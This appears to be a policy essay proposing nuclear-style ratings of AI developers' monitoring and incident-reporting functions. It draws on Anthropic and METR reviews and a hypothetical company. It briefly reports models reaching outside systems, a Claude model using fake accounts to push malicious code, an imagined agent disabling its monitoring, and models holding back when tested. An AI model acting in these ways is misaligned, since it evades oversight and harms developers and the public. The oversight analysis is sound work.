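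Timing is an easier place to start. Anthropic's risk report distinguishes monitoring that checks an agent's actions afterwards from controls that block them, and it analyses reversible and irreversible harm separately. A regulator could combine these distinctions by rating late detection according to whether the harm can be reversed. If an agent deletes files that have a backup, late detection is a degraded function because staff can still restore the files. If an agent sends the model's weights to an outside server, late detection should count as a lost function because nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.

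To credit only the backups already in place, raters would need dated records and some proof that the backups are independent. In the four Claude incidents, for example, the models were supposed to be working in simulations with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them. They were also running without the security safeguards of Anthropic's released models, as is standard in such tests, so a rating should give no credit for those safeguards. All four tests came from the same outside partner, so repeating the arrangement added no independent protection.

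METR's reason for accepting "low" is a harder case. A model's inability to cause a catastrophe protects the public for now, but nobody designed it as a safeguard, and the developer is working to remove it. A regulator could reasonably count this inability in a current rating, as long as the rating expired when the developer began using a more capable model.

### Self-found and missed weaknesses

The NRC does not count drill mistakes against a plant if the plant finds and corrects them itself. It does count mistakes the plant misses, as well as faults in the plan. A similar exemption for AI could cover a model that misbehaves in a contained test, as long as the developer records the behaviour and deals with the cause. It should not cover a monitoring system that never worked.

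Anthropic's search for the security incidents is a good test of the idea. The incidents were real events, since the models reached other organisations' systems, so the exemption would not cover them. The search itself resembles a plant's critique of its own drill:

1. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July.
2. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January.
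3. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Under an NRC-style rule, Anthropic would deserve credit for finding the fourth incident before an outsider did. The incomplete first search could still count as a missed weakness, because the company already had the transcripts. The prospect of outside review seems to have helped before METR read anything.

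The rule needs someone who can tell what the developer missed. An NRC inspector watches the exercise and makes an independent list, but nobody can read 481 million transcripts. A reviewer could instead plant invented incidents among the real records. If the developer's search found 45 of the 50 planted, it would probably be missing about a tenth of the real incidents that were equally hard to spot, and more of the subtle ones. METR's new access at Anthropic might allow such a test. Reviewers have no general right to run one at other companies, though the AI Office could try to use its powers for this.

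### Examples first, open judgement last

Published examples help inspectors rate similar faults the same way and let outsiders check the ratings. AI regulators have few to publish. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. According to CalMatters (2025), state politicians can see the reports, though trade secrets may be removed, and in 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will begin producing a report on the incidents. Outside reviews have a similar problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative.

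The NRC publishes generic examples for security while keeping the findings at particular plants secret. An AI regulator could do the same with invented examples, without waiting for real cases.

The nearest thing to a severity scale for AI incidents is a plot in a June progress report by METR (2026). It places incidents by how deceptive the agent was and by "overreach", meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. The plot could support a useful set of examples, but its two scales measure the model's conduct, not the developer's performance. An NRC-style rating would be worse for a developer whose monitoring was broken but whose model happened to behave well than for one whose model behaved very badly in a test where containment worked.

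The last borrowed rule would restrict open-ended judgement to cases that no ordinary method fits, but at present expert judgement is the ordinary method in AI oversight. Even before it had many rules, a regulator could have reviewers write down their initial estimates separately before discussing a case, and say which fact would change the result. When the same kind of fault came up repeatedly, the regulator could write a rule for it, as the NRC did after plants shipped radioactive material in the wrong packages.

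### A rating table for incident reports

New York's reporting duty is specific enough to show how a rating could work. Under the RAISE Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The function is the ability to recognise such an incident and report it in time. The following table is an illustration, and no regulator uses it:

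| Rating | What would have happened if an incident had occurred during the fault |
|---|---|
| Yellow: function lost | The developer would not have reported it within 15 days |
| White: function degraded | The developer would have reported it after 72 hours but within 15 days |
| Green: function kept | A backup already in place would have led to a report within 72 hours |

The 15-day boundary borrows California's deadline. In this table, time runs from the moment when evidence of the incident first reaches the developer's systems.

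Here is a hypothetical finding at an invented company, Larkfield AI. In March 2027, a reviewer learns that the automatic monitor on Larkfield's internal coding agents still emails its alerts to a duty team that the company disbanded in January. Every Monday morning, a different group reads all of the previous week's agent records. Its written instructions are to call a legal officer if anything looks serious, and the officer can file a report within a day. No incident has occurred.

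The reviewer assumes that an agent disables part of its monitoring on a Monday afternoon, just after the weekly reading, in a way that meets the legal definition. Nobody reads the alert. The group sees the record seven days later, and the officer files the report on the eighth day. The backup works but is late, so the finding is White.

Small changes in the facts would change the colour:

- If the group read only one record in 20, it would probably never see the incident. The finding would be Yellow.
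- If a trained engineer had also been receiving the alerts, the report would have gone out in time. The finding would be Green.
- If Larkfield redirected the emails the day after the reviewer found the fault, the finding would still be White, because that backup did not exist before.

The example also exposes a weakness in the legal deadline. Larkfield could argue that it learned of the incident only when the group read the record, so a report one day later would be well within 72 hours. A regulator might reply that the unread alert gave the company enough information. If Larkfield's argument prevailed, a developer that ignored its own alerts would have more time to report. The table avoids this dispute by counting from the first evidence.

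New York may not be able to use such a table yet. The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to submit a report, but at Larkfield there was nothing to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking authority under the act as broad. It is unclear whether that authority extends to rating a developer's readiness.

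### Where reactors and AI models differ

Nuclear regulators had advantages that AI regulators lack. When the NRC began its ratings, plants had operated for decades under detailed federal requirements, and engineers agreed on the central danger. Anthropic's risk report alone covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, which could cause harm in very different ways.

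This objection rules out copying the NRC's thresholds, but it is a weaker argument against rating functions. Just as a plant must be able to notify the authorities whatever started the accident, a developer must be able to halt an agent whether it is misaligned or controlled by a criminal. A regulator could begin with duties that are already specific, such as reporting deadlines. It could not yet write a good flowchart for deciding whether a model is aligned, because there is no agreed test for alignment, so METR's kind of review is the better tool for that question.

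AI also changes much faster than reactors do. METR measures progress partly by how long people need to do the tasks that models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed this task length doubling every four months. At that rate, it would more than quadruple during the 255 days that the NRC allows itself for a rating. METR's November review of Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July came out 113 days after that date, which is nearly enough time for one doubling. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the full title of their update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is struggling to keep up.

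A rating of the developer's arrangements should stay valid longer than a rating of a model. Larkfield's unread mailbox, for example, would be just as useless for its next three models. But a more capable model could make the same fault more dangerous, for instance by doing serious damage in the days before anyone read the records. Ratings would therefore have to be finished within weeks, and the NRC's process of conferences and appeals would be too slow. A major new model should also trigger a new review of the scenarios.

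Another difference is that an AI model, unlike a pump, may behave better if it recognises a test. In July, during a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better afterwards, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. METR (2026) had already raised test awareness as a weakness of alignment assessments in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report.

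Rating safeguards instead of behaviour reduces the problem, because the reviewer assumes that the model is trying to cause harm and asks what would stop it. But testers often check a safeguard by asking a model to attack it, and a model that deliberately held back would make a weak safeguard look strong. Reviewers can partly guard against this by having human experts attack the safeguard too, and by checking records of ordinary use. They should give less credit to a safeguard that only one model has attacked.

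### Who would act on a rating

A White finding matters at a nuclear plant because it leads to extra inspection. The AI Office could use its existing powers to attach similar consequences to its own findings. For example, it could respond to a Green finding with a technical discussion, a White one with a formal demand for information and a Yellow one with its own evaluation of the model. Publishing these responses in advance would make it harder for a developer to bargain over them. So far the Office has emphasised discussion, and its enforcement powers are only four months old.

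The American states have less capacity. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general's unit was still recruiting in November. The penalties are also small. The act's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The European maximum is at least 15 times that share. One strength of New York's system is that large developers must pay for the state's oversight.

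METR has much more technical skill than authority. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever power METR has. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's terms have improved since then. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. These terms make METR a credible source of findings, but METR still cannot make Anthropic act on them.

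It would be sensible for outside reviewers to establish the facts and for a public authority to assign the rating and enforce the response. It is not certain which US authority that would be. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would replace significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. He also relays Calvin's complaint that the bill seems to make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI company from developing or deploying its systems.
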